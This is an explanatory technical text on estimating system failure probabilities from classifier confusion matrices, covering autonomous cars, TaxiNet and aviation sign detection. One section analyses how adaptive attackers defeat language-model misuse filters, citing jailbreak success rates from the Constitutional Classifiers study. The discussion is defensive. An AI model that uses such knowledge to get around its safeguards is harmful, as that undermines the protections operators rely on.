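To check whether errors occur together over time, testers need recordings that preserve the order of the frames and identify each object. They can then calculate how often the classifier misses a pedestrian that it missed in the previous frame. The 250 pedestrians give 750 pairs of successive frames, and about 75 of these begin with a miss. If misses are independent, about 7 or 8 of those 75 pairs should also end with a miss. If the classifier misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame, about 39 should.

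That rate alone doesn't show how long misses last. The table compares independent misses with two other patterns. In one, the chance of a miss depends only on the previous frame. In the other, the classifier misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame.

| Misses in a row so far | Next miss, independent | Next miss, one-frame memory | Next miss, 5% always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 53% | 53% |
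| 2 | 10% | 53% | 95% |
| 3 | 10% | 53% | 99.7% |

Both dependent patterns happen to give the car that takes four looks a failure probability of 5.8%. But for a system that fails only after ten straight misses, the probability is 0.03% with one-frame memory, 5% if some pedestrians are undetectable, and one in ten billion if misses are independent.

The analyst therefore also needs the lengths of the runs of misses. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on small moving targets, converts each target's frames into a sequence of hits and misses and reports the longest run of misses. If misses were independent and the miss rate were 10%, 90% of runs would last one frame and only one in 1,000 would last longer than three. A run looks shorter than it was if the recording begins or ends during it.

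A miss rate that changes with distance can also produce long runs. If the classifier misses most distant pedestrians and few near ones, the misses will cluster early in each approach, even if they are independent at any given distance. The analyst can allow for this by shuffling the results between pedestrians within each distance band and finding the longest run again. Repeating this a thousand times shows what run lengths to expect from the miss rates alone. If the longest run in the real recordings is longer than in nearly all the shuffles, the errors are dependent.

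Counting whole encounters is more direct. For each of the 250 pedestrians, the analyst applies the car's rule to the four reports in order and records whether the car would have stopped. About 7 encounters should fail if misses are independent, and about 14 and 25, respectively, under the other two patterns in the first table. This count needs no assumption about how errors combine within an encounter, but it applies only to approaches like the recorded ones, because the car's later images change if it brakes differently.

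*The missing link* (2021), a safety case for a driving system's perception, has the same gap. It defines hazards by sequences of errors, but the component's tests measure errors in single frames. The paper connects the two with a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence using the probabilities of the errors in its frames. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may cause repeated position errors that a clear day would not.

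The braking experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues also counted whole encounters. Their model assumes that the chance of detection depends only on the current state. Dependent misses may partly explain why plain rates gave the wrong safety probability there, but the experiment did not separate this effect from the change in detection rate with distance.

### Adding memory to the model

One repair is to let the chance of a miss depend on the previous report. Let a be the chance of a miss after a miss, and b the chance of a miss after a detection. To keep the overall miss rate at m, b must equal m(1 − a) / (1 − m). The four-look car needs no extra states for this, because after the first look its speed already shows the last report: speed 2 follows a miss, and speed 1 follows a detection. Its failure probability becomes

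m × [a + 2(1 − a)b].

For an overall miss rate of 10%, this gives:

| Miss after a miss | Miss after a detection | Average run of misses | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1 frames | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 2 frames | 5.6% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 5 frames | 8.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10 frames | 9.0% |

In most other models, the analyst has to add the previous report to the state, which multiplies the number of states by up to the number of classes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a two-state chain of this kind to simulate missed vehicles. It sets the overall miss rate separately from the average duration of a miss, which ranges up to 10 seconds.

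In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated such chains from data instead. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on nuScenes recordings and counted how often an object detected in one frame was detected again in the next, and how often a missed object was then detected. They fitted separate rates for each combination of direction, distance and visibility. Since many combinations had few examples, they used a statistical model that pulls each estimate towards those for neighbouring areas.

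A model whose state records only past misses can leave out other errors that persist, such as errors in position. In one of Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations, a car with only a camera came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. The versions with lidar never came that close. The camera-only car detected the pedestrian about as often as they did, but its estimates of the pedestrian's position were wrong. Their model draws a new position error for each frame. If the real error persists, as when rain repeatedly shifts an oncoming car's apparent position, the analyst has to include that error in the state too.

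The rates also depend on the time between frames. Annotators marked nuScenes objects every half second, but a car may classify images ten times a second. In a two-state chain with an overall miss rate of 10%, a 50% chance of another miss after half a second corresponds to about 87% after a tenth of a second. Using the 50% figure for every frame would greatly underestimate how long gaps in detection last.

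Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, avoid fixed frames by using a continuous-time chain that switches at random between detecting and missing. They give a condition under which the average squared control error stays bounded. In a one-variable example, suppose the error grows by 65% a second during a miss and shrinks by 63% a second during detection, and the system misses 10% of the time. The condition then holds only if the average gap in detection is shorter than about 0.94 seconds. Gaps averaging half a second satisfy it and gaps averaging two seconds do not, although the miss rate is the same.

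### Hidden hard cases

A one-frame memory still gives every missed pedestrian the same chance of detection at the next look. If some pedestrians are undetectable throughout an encounter, the analyst can add a hidden variable that marks each pedestrian as an ordinary or a hard case. The model checker computes the failure probability for each kind, and the analyst averages the results, weighted by how common each kind is. This method gives the 5.8% for the four-look car. Motro and Ghosh's "detectable" property is a version of this variable that can change during the encounter, such as when a person steps out of a shadow.

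The analyst estimates the share of hard cases from the encounters in which the classifier missed the pedestrian on every look. If this happened with 12 of the 250 pedestrians, the 95% interval for the share would run from about 2.5% to 8%. Longer recordings distinguish hard cases from chance misses more reliably. If the cause is something the car can measure, such as fog, the analyst can include it in the known state instead.

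The interval chains of the previous section do not automatically provide this protection. They let the miss rate vary between looks, but only up to the upper end of its interval, which is 12% for 100 misses in 1,000 images. In the pattern with undetectable pedestrians, the chance of another miss after a first is 53%.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

An analyst who cannot model the dependence can still compute the worst case. The four-look car fails only if the classifier misses at least twice. With a 10% miss rate at each look, there are on average 0.4 misses per approach, so at most 20% of approaches can contain two or more. The failure probability reaches 20% if the classifier misses on looks 1 and 3 in one tenth of approaches and on looks 2 and 4 in another tenth, because the car gets no two detections in a row in those approaches. This is twice the 10% that results when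 all four looks agree. The failure probability can also be zero, if no approach contains more than one miss.

Pairs of looks can give a tighter bound. Every failure of this car includes misses at looks 1 and 3, at looks 2 and 3, or at looks 2 and 4. The failure probability therefore cannot exceed the sum of those three joint miss probabilities, however the errors depend on one another. If testers found a joint miss rate of 2% for each pair, the bound would be 6%.

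When the target failure probability is very low, the bound that uses only the miss rate is too weak to be practical. Showing a failure probability below one in a million would require a miss rate below one in two million. Demonstrating that rate would take about six million independent images without a miss for each of the four looks. Testing three million whole approaches would take less data.

### Tracking across frames

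A classifier's raw miss rate exaggerates the danger from short gaps in detection, because a car's tracker can use earlier frames to fill in an isolated miss. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, keeps a confirmed object through at most two consecutive missed frames, provided that the last real detection was confident enough. After that, it removes the object. If misses are independent and have a probability of 10%, a tracker that bridges two frames loses a pedestrian only after three misses in a row, which have a probability of 0.1%.

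Tracking helps much less when an object is missed for many frames in a row. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 1 in 100 trillion. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability that a given 14 frames are all misses is 2.5%. Keeping undetected objects for longer would bridge more gaps, but the tracker would also keep phantom objects and people who have left the road for longer.

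A tracker cannot retain an object the detector has never found. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) reports that the pipeline never produced a matching track for one target, a pair in a staged handover. Later stages could not correct the error because they never received the target. The four-look car has the same problem with the 5% of pedestrians its classifier never detects. At best, tracking could reduce its failure probability from 5.8% to 5%.

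If the car uses a tracker, the analyst should build the confusion matrix from the tracker's output and then test for dependence again, because tracking itself correlates errors across frames. With the two-frame tracker, a pedestrian is missing from the output 0.1% of the time if the detector's misses are independent. But once the pedestrian has disappeared, the chance that they are also missing from the next frame is 10%, which is 100 times as high. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* leaves tracking to future work.

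A system that learns from past frames can even become less likely to detect an object the longer it stays in view. The same gated pipeline tracked a black pickup for a whole flight while it was parked across a driveway, but rejected it at a later stage. The pipeline's model of the scene had learned to treat a vehicle in that spot as normal, so it rated the pickup as less unusual with each additional frame.

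## Checking that the test conditions match operation

Testers can look for dependent errors in recordings they already have, but it is harder to check whether those recordings resemble the conditions the machine will operate in. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that they do, treating the test images for each true state as independent draws from a fixed distribution. They call relaxing these assumptions a challenging but important task for future research.

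Applying a result about a model to a real machine requires assumptions, such as that the test conditions match operation. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. In their formulation, if the model has a property and the assumptions hold for this machine in this environment, then the machine has the property too. One of their examples is "no distribution shift", which they note can be refuted by data. They also found that papers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception.

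Test conditions can fail to match operation because some classes become more common, the classifier makes more errors in some conditions, or the controller takes the machine into states that the test set barely covers.

### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose pedestrians become more common but look the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift, meaning that class frequencies change while the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Every row of the confusion matrix then remains valid, so the analyst only has to replace the class prevalences in the test set with those expected in operation.

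Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, recommend this correction for medical classifiers. Their measure is

expected cost = the sum over true classes k of P(k) × [the sum over reports j of c(k, j) × α(k, j)],

where P(k) is the prevalence of class k in operation and c(k, j) is the cost of reporting class k as j. In a system analysis, the failure probability that the model checker computes for each true class takes the place of the inner sum. Near a school, where a pedestrian might be waiting at one approach in five instead of one in 50, the four-look car fails to stop in 0.56% of all approaches instead of 0.056%.

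Godau and colleagues tested the correction on 30 medical image tasks. They measured each classifier on a test set with equal numbers of every class, then on sets in which class sizes differed by up to a factor of ten. Accuracy changed by as much as 41 percentage points. The corrected cost stayed reliable even when the estimates of the new prevalences were slightly wrong.

The correction works only if the class determines what the image looks like, as a disease produces a visible lesion, and nothing else about the images changes. The school example may break the second condition because more of the pedestrians there are children. If the classifier misses children more often than adults, its miss rate for pedestrians as a whole rises. Godau and colleagues therefore still consider it essential to validate on data from the new setting.

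A recent medical competition had both problems. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, asked teams to detect early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the oesophagus. They scored entries using 100 normal images for each image with neoplasia, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. One team, from the University of Tokyo, reported a precision of 1.1% on a separate development set, at the threshold where its classifier caught 90% of the neoplasia images. At a ratio of 100 to one, that precision means the classifier flagged about 80% of the normal images.

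Prevalence alone does not explain this poor result. The chance that the classifier scores a random neoplasia image above a random normal one does not depend on prevalence, yet it fell from 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images to 0.771 on the development set. The images within the classes had probably changed, which the team attributes to differences between hospitals and imaging conditions. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, while the hidden images came from twelve. An analyst can make the same comparison for other classifiers. If recall and the false-alarm rate change along with the class mix, correcting the prevalences is not enough.

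### When the error rate depends on the weather

Suppose the classifier in the four-look car misses 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog. If 20% of the test images show fog, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, and the formula 3m² − 2m³ gives 2.8%, as before.

But fog usually lasts for the whole approach. In clear weather the car fails 0.7% of the time, and in fog 21.6%. If 20% of approaches take place in fog, the correct average is

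0.8 × 0.7% + 0.2 × 21.6% ≈ 4.9%.

| Share of approaches in fog | Average miss rate | Failure probability from the average | Correct failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| 100% | 30% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

The 2.8% estimate is wrong even though the test set contains the right amount of fog. If the car moves to a region that is foggy half the time, the failure probability rises to 11.2%, four times the estimate. The calculation is similar to the one for pedestrians the classifier can never detect, but engineers can measure fog and keep separate counts for it.

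Using the average miss rate understates the failure probability here because the failure curve bends upwards at low miss rates, but it overstates the probability for other requirements. For example, if one miss in ten images is enough to violate the property, the average miss rate of 10% gives a failure probability of 65%, while correctly averaging the failure probabilities for clear weather and fog gives 52%. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the pooled matrix gives a cautious estimate.

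Estimating a separate matrix for each condition takes more data. If 200 of 1,000 test images show fog and the classifier misses the pedestrian in 60 of them, the 95% interval for the miss rate in fog is about 24% to 37%. The car's failure probability in fog could then be anywhere from 14% to 31%. Adding images of clear weather would not narrow that range.

### A separate matrix for each condition

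*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* applies this idea to TaxiNet by dividing Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and building a confusion matrix for each. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. Its typical mistakes also changed. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, TaxiNet reported this correctly for 964 bright images and reported "centred, pointing left" for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621.

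A scenario in this method is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. The analyst builds a Markov chain for each condition and reduces each scenario to two sets of numbers. For every starting state s, b(s) is the probability of failing before the scenario ends, and A(s, s′) is the probability of surviving and ending in state s′. If scenario 2 follows scenario 1, the probability of failing in either is

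b₁(s) + the sum over s′ of A₁(s, s′) × b₂(s′).

The study illustrates this with two states. A scenario that starts in state 1 ends in failure with probability 0.2, in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. For a scenario that starts in state 2, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The probability that a system starting in state 1 fails within two consecutive scenarios is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

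The table gives results for TaxiNet over two scenarios of 20 steps each. The assumed starting position is correct with at least 90% probability, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Lighting | Failure, starting centred and straight | Failure, starting far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
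| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled matrix | 30.7% | 39.9% |

For a centred start, the pooled figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones, because it assumes that the lighting is chosen at random again at every step. It may still be close to the average failure rate over many runs. TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, at most about 33% would fail. With separate matrices, an operator can see that the system is far safer by day and decide whether to allow it at night.

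The order of conditions may be unknown in advance. The study handles this by looking for a limit ε and a condition on the starting state such that every scenario fails with probability at most ε and leaves the surviving runs satisfying the same condition. Any k scenarios, in any order, then fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In the two-state example, suppose neither state has more than 70% of the starting probability. The highest chance of failure is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the surviving runs meet the same condition. The study's printed limit of 0.15 is too low. For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306, so the chance of failure is at most 52% over two scenarios and 84% over five. For bright scenarios alone, the study's proven limit is 0.01 from suitable starting positions, so the chance of failure is at most 5% over five scenarios.

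The second case study is a simulated model race car that finds its position by lidar, and its conditions are the segments of the track. The car fails if it hits the edge or takes more than 30 steps over a segment. From a good start, it failed with probability 34% on four left turns, 7% on four right turns and zero on four straights. The study suggests that the car may be acceptable on a clockwise loop but not on an anticlockwise one without further work. The bound on failure probability when the order of segments is unknown is loose. It is 43% for four segments without left turns, though even four right turns in a row give only 7%.

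Combining scenarios also saves computing time. Preparing all the study's TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, and they could then be joined in any order almost immediately, while PRISM took 482 seconds for a single model of 64 bright scenarios in a row.

These probabilities come from simplified models, and the study advises treating them with caution. It assumes that the race car's controller always has correct information about which kind of segment the car is on. It also treats lighting as either bright or dark, although dusk falls gradually, so an analyst using the method has to decide where one condition ends and the next begins.

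### States that the controller makes common

The test set can match the weather in operation and still contain few images of the situations in which the machine fails. In the TaxiNet model, the aircraft starts centred and pointing straight. The controller turns it right at the first step with probability 27%, mostly because the network misclassifies the straight heading as left. This puts the aircraft one band right of centre, pointing right. It then drifts into the outermost band, still pointing right, with probability 20%. From there it leaves the taxiway at the next step with probability 17%.

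Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 0.9%, which is over 99% of the model's total probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three control steps. Nearly the whole result therefore depends on how TaxiNet classifies images taken in the outermost right band with the aircraft pointing right. Only 629 of the 11,108 test images come from that band. If headings were distributed the same way across all positions, about 112 of those images would also show a right heading.

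The model does not use even those 112 separately, because it has one matrix for position and another for heading. TaxiNet reported the correct position band for 84% of images in the central band, 36% in the outermost right band and 25% in the outermost left band. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better performance on the centre line to training mainly on runs along that line. TaxiNet's heading errors may also become more common away from the line. If this increase doubled the last of the three probabilities to 34%, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps would also double, to about 1.8%.

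Testers can put the machine into each state on purpose, because collecting more images during ordinary, well-steered runs would add few from the edge of the taxiway. For its simulated agent, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* took 200 position estimates in each of the 576 squares of the map, regardless of how often the agent would visit it. Testers could park a real aircraft at chosen distances and angles from the line and take photographs at different times of day.

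*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) measures perception errors along complete runs, divides the states into regions and computes a separate error bound for each region. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a limit from past errors that new errors will stay within in a stated share of cases. Complete runs include the states that the controller actually produces, in the order they occur. But they reflect only that controller, and a new one may steer the system into regions where the old runs provide few errors to measure.

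### Testing an old model against new conditions

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* offers a procedure for checking whether the old analysis still applies before a company deploys a machine in a new city. The procedure reuses the intervals fitted to the original data.

1. Collect labelled data in the new environment.
2. For each true state, use the new counts to build a Bayesian distribution over the possible rows of error rates.
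3. Draw many rows from this distribution and record the share that lie entirely within the old intervals. This share is the confidence that the old model covers the state.
4. Take the median of these confidences over all states.

The old safety result then applies to the new environment with that confidence. For the four-look car, 100 misses in 1,000 images gave an interval from 8.2% to 12.0% for the miss rate. If a test in the new city produces 30 misses in 200 images, the confidence that the new rate lies within this interval is about 9%. With 20 misses in 200 images, the same observed rate as in the original test, the confidence is still only 63%. With 200 misses in 2,000 images, it exceeds 99%. Low confidence can therefore mean either that conditions have changed or that the new test was too small.

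The study tested the procedure on its simulated agent. In four environments identical to the original, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten others, where a constant error shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units, the confidence was zero to four decimal places.

The comparison was easy, though. Even the smallest of those shifts cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%, so counting failures would have revealed the problem. The study left out smaller shifts, for which an analyst would most need the procedure, because it was unclear whether they fell outside the model.

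The median is also a weak summary for safety, because almost half the states could have zero confidence without changing it. The study used the median because states with little new data made the minimum too low to be useful, but the study's formal guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the method. Even a high minimum would not be enough, because the old model must cover all the rows at once.

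Low confidence means that the old result no longer supports the claim, though the machine may still be safe in the new city. The analyst has to build a new matrix from the new data.

### Finding a mismatch in practice

Before testing, engineers should write down the conditions in which the machine may operate. The car industry calls this description the operational design domain. It covers factors such as light, weather, road type, speed and camera model, and should give measurable limits. For example, a tester can use "visibility above 200 metres" to decide whether an image belongs in the test set, but "good weather" is too vague. The description also has to cover detours. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an autonomous car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its route is closed.

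The analyst then uses operating logs to find how often each condition occurs. The analyst should count the occasions that matter to the requirement, such as approaches to a crosswalk, because counting hours or kilometres can give a different mix of conditions. Suppose 79% of the four-look car's approaches are in clear weather, 20% in fog and 1% in snow, and the test set contains no snow. Clear weather and fog together contribute 4.9 percentage points to the failure probability. Snow contributes between zero and one point, so the total is between 4.9% and 5.9%.

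An untested condition that occurs 1% of the time has little effect on an estimate of this size. If the target were one failure in a million approaches, the company could not support the claim without either testing in snow or keeping the car off the road when it snows.

Logs can reveal a change in error rates even if nobody has labelled the images. In TaxiNet's heading matrix, the network outputs "straight" for 67.5% of straight headings, 4.3% of left ones and 37.7% of right ones. So whatever the mix of headings, no more than 67.5% of its outputs should be "straight", apart from chance variation. If a long log shows 85%, the pooled error rates cannot be correct for those conditions. A run of sunny days could produce such a log, because the network recognises headings much better in bright light. A log that stays under the limit does not show that the error rates are unchanged, since different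 rates can also produce a share below 67.5%.

To measure the error rates themselves, staff have to label some images from operation. Suppose they label 100 pedestrian images each month and investigate whenever the classifier missed 16 or more. If the true miss rate is still 10%, they will investigate needlessly in about 4% of months. If it has doubled to 20%, they have an 87% chance of noticing in the first month. These probabilities assume that each image comes from a separate encounter.

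Software can do some of the labelling. If the car detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, the software can check the recording to see whether the classifier missed the same person at 40 metres. This takes little manual work, but it leaves out everyone the classifier never detected, so the resulting miss rate is too low.

### Wrong labels and updated classifiers

Labeling errors can make the measured rates wrong even when the test represents operation well. Suppose 1,000 images each contain a pedestrian and the classifier misses 100 of them. The annotators overlook 40 of the pedestrians, including 30 that the classifier also missed, because both have trouble with cases such as a dark figure in a dark doorway. The matrix then records 70 misses among 960 pedestrians, a miss rate of 7.3% instead of the true 10%, and the four-look car's computed failure probability falls from 2.8% to 1.5%.

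Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. An annotator may label a life-size poster as a pedestrian, and when the classifier correctly reports "clear", the matrix counts a miss. Such mislabeling matters most when the target is strict. A target of one failure in a million approaches required a miss rate of 0.058% if the classifier's errors were independent, but if 1% of the pedestrian labels are wrong in this way, a perfect classifier would appear to have a miss rate of 1%.

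Testers usually look for wrong labels among the images where the classifier and the label disagree. This finds errors such as a poster labeled as a person, but it misses people whom both the annotator and the classifier overlooked. Correcting only the disagreements therefore tends to make the classifier look better than it is. Testers should also relabel a random sample of the images where the two agree, preferably using another sensor such as lidar.

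A confusion matrix describes one version of a classifier, and retraining can make the system less safe even while improving the average miss rate. Suppose an update lowers the miss rate in clear weather from 5% to 3% but raises it in fog from 30% to 36%. With 20% fog, the overall miss rate falls from 10% to 9.6%, but the four-look car's failure probability rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. Testers therefore need to measure the confusion matrix for every condition again after each update and repeat the system calculation. They need to do the same after a change of camera or image processing, since either can alter the classifier's input.

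If developers use the test images to improve the classifier, those images no longer give a fair estimate of its errors on new images. This can happen by accident. One team in the competition that Jaspers and colleagues organised trained on older public collections before using the competition's data. Its results were excellent in cross-validation but much weaker on the leaderboard, and it warned that some of the same images might be in both the older collections and the competition's data. Keeping a sealed test set helps, but developers learn a little from each published result, so testers need to add new images over time.

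### When someone chooses the inputs

Unlike fog, people may look for the classifier's weaknesses. An error rate is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Someone who wants the classifier to fail can ignore those frequencies and choose an input it gets wrong. For example, a filter that misses one harmful request in a million has a miss rate of 0.0001%, but the rate is 100% for someone who has found that request and keeps sending it.

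Companies that run language models face this problem with misuse filters, which are classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But four participants passed all eight levels of a public test that the company held in February 2025.

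The two results are compatible because 4.4% is an average over those particular 10,000 attempts. It is not an upper limit on the success rate of a person who can see each response and try again. Even if every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. A person who learns from each response may need fewer. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 4.4%, but it would not make the test more like what such a person would do.

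Separate matrices for separate conditions do not solve this either, because the person can search for an input that fits none of those conditions. Developers can pay skilled people to attack the filter and report how many succeed within a given number of hours. The result indicates how much effort an attack takes, but a successful input may exist even if nobody finds one.

The ordinary error rates still apply to users who are not trying to cause errors. For example, the false-alarm rate predicts how often the filter will block harmless requests, if the test requests resemble those users' requests. For a determined attacker, the cautious choice is to set the filter's miss rate to 100% in the system model and calculate the protection provided by the other safeguards, such as limits on repeated attempts and human review of suspicious accounts.

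## Setting requirements on the classifier from a system target

An engineer who has not yet trained or bought a classifier has no confusion matrix to analyse, but usually knows how often the whole system is allowed to fail. The engineer can work backwards from that limit to the error rates the classifier must achieve.

Suppose the four-look car may fail to stop for at most 0.1% of the pedestrians it approaches. By the formula for this car, the miss rate m must satisfy

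3m² − 2m³ ≤ 0.001.

Ignoring the small cubic term gives m ≤ √(0.001 / 3), or 1.83%; the exact limit is 1.84%. Making the system limit ten times stricter, at 0.01%, would reduce the permitted miss rate only to 0.58%, about a third of its previous value, because this car fails only when there are at least two misses.

Larger models rarely give such a short formula. For these, the analyst can run the model checker at several miss rates to find the highest one that meets the limit. This works only if more errors always mean more failures. For the car that must pass a parked cart, one kind of error made needless stops rarer, so no single maximum describes the acceptable rates.

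If a classifier were tested on 162 independent images and missed none, the result would support the 1.84% limit with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for TaxiNet's empty cells. But a classifier with a true miss rate of 1%, well within the limit, would pass this test only 20% of the time. A test of 1,400 images that allows up to 17 misses gives the same confidence, and the same classifier would pass it 83% of the time.

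The 1.84% also holds only if misses are independent. If the classifier always either detects a pedestrian in all four looks or misses in all four, the miss rate per look must be at most 0.1%. Showing that takes about 3,000 images, each of a different pedestrian, with no misses.

### From an aviation objective to a miss rate

The 0.1% limit above is arbitrary. In aviation, it would come from a safety assessment, which limits the probability of each harmful event according to its severity. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses such a limit to derive a requirement on a neural network. The network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, the assessment rates a failed warning as minor, which permits one failure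 in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After an adjustment for an average of two signs per flight, the sign detector may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

The detector gets 12 images of each sign and confirms it if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. With independent misses, the probability of this is

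the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which brings the computed failure probability down to about 0.5 in 10,000.

The method also determines how many test images are needed. Pai wants the measured rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate, which is half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, with a 0.1% risk of error. The worst-case formula, which also appears in the UPPAAL manual, then gives 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that other methods could give smaller numbers. For a rate near 10%, the normal approximation gives about 6,800.

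In an earlier assessment of the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) used a rougher formula, required only 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%. Under Pai's formula, that combination fails 4 times in 10,000, which is twice the objective.

Pai acknowledges that 12 successive images of one sign are not independent, but argues that engineers can assume independence when setting a requirement, provided that they do not rely on it when they verify the finished system. However, meeting the per-image limit does not guarantee that the system meets the objective. A network that missed 1% of signs in all 12 images and 9% of images of the other signs would meet the 10% limit, but it would fail to confirm at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate. Pai also lists the objective for the whole sequence as a requirement, and only a test of whole approaches would reveal this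 problem. To show a failure rate of no more than 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers need about 15,000 approaches to different signs without a failure.

Pai describes these requirements as more optimistic than they should be because the derivation omits false alarms, which he plans to add later. He also finds that current European guidance on machine learning in aviation does not explain how to derive performance requirements from a safety objective.

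For cars, *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) recommends a similar order of work but does not calculate error rates. Engineers first specify how the car must behave in each scenario and assess the hazards of misbehaviour, whatever its cause. They then trace requirements for the machine-learning component back to that specification.

### Contracts between controller and classifier

Different teams or companies often build the classifier and the controller. An assume-guarantee contract lets them work separately. Under such a contract, a component will deliver the stated guarantees if its surroundings meet the stated assumptions. For example, a brake supplier might guarantee that a car stops within 20 metres, assuming a dry road and a speed of at most 50 km/h.

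Engineers can combine such contracts, so that the contracts of two parts give a contract for the system they form. They can also divide the system's contract by that of an existing part, an operation called the quotient, to get a contract for the missing part. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that does these calculations. In one small example, a system must turn any input i of at most 1 into an output of at most 2i + 1. An existing part guarantees an output of at most 2i for inputs up to 2. The missing part therefore receives at most 2 and must add no more than 1 to its input.

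The program, also called Pacti, may return a contract that is stricter than necessary so that it stays short and mentions only the missing part's own inputs and outputs. If the other contracts hold, the system will meet its target with any component that satisfies this contract, though a component that violates it may still be safe.

The case study, which Caltech researchers worked on, uses the car and crosswalk from the 2021 study. The classifier is the missing part, and the calculation needs two contracts.

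The system contract requires the car to stop for a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the car's distance from the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. This minimum falls from 89.1% at d = 1 to zero at d = 10. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* explains that the designers accept a lower probability when the car is far away.

The controller contract states how well the car does with an imperfect classifier. Let TP be the true positive rate for pedestrians, another name for their recall. The researchers chose a series of values for TP, drew several sets of misclassification rates for each, and computed the probability of a correct stop from the Markov chain. They then used an optimiser to find the highest straight line that lay below all the results:

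probability of a correct stop ≥ 1.58 TP − 0.622, if TP is at least 0.6.

To derive the classifier's contract by hand, require the controller's guarantee to be at least as high as the system's target:

1.58 TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 − 0.099d.

Adding 0.622 to both sides and dividing by 1.58 gives

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

At d = 2, the classifier must detect at least 1.02 − 0.126 = 89.4% of pedestrians, and the car then stops correctly about 79% of the time, as the target requires. With these rounded figures the guarantee is 79.1% and the target 79.2%, so a real requirement should round upwards. At d = 8, the formula gives 51.6%, but the controller's guarantee doesn't apply below 60%, so the classifier must detect at least 60%. This minimum sets the requirement at distances beyond about 6.7. It is the lowest rate the researchers sampled, so a lower rate might also be safe.

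The classifier's designers can work to these numbers without knowing how the controller works, but they still have to allow for limited test data. For example, 900 detections in 1,000 images would not be enough to show that the classifier meets the 89.4% requirement, because the 95% confidence interval starts at 88.0%.

### What the sampled line leaves open

The line lies below every result the researchers computed, but nobody has proved that it lies below all possible ones. A confusion matrix they did not sample could have the same true positive rate and a lower probability of success.

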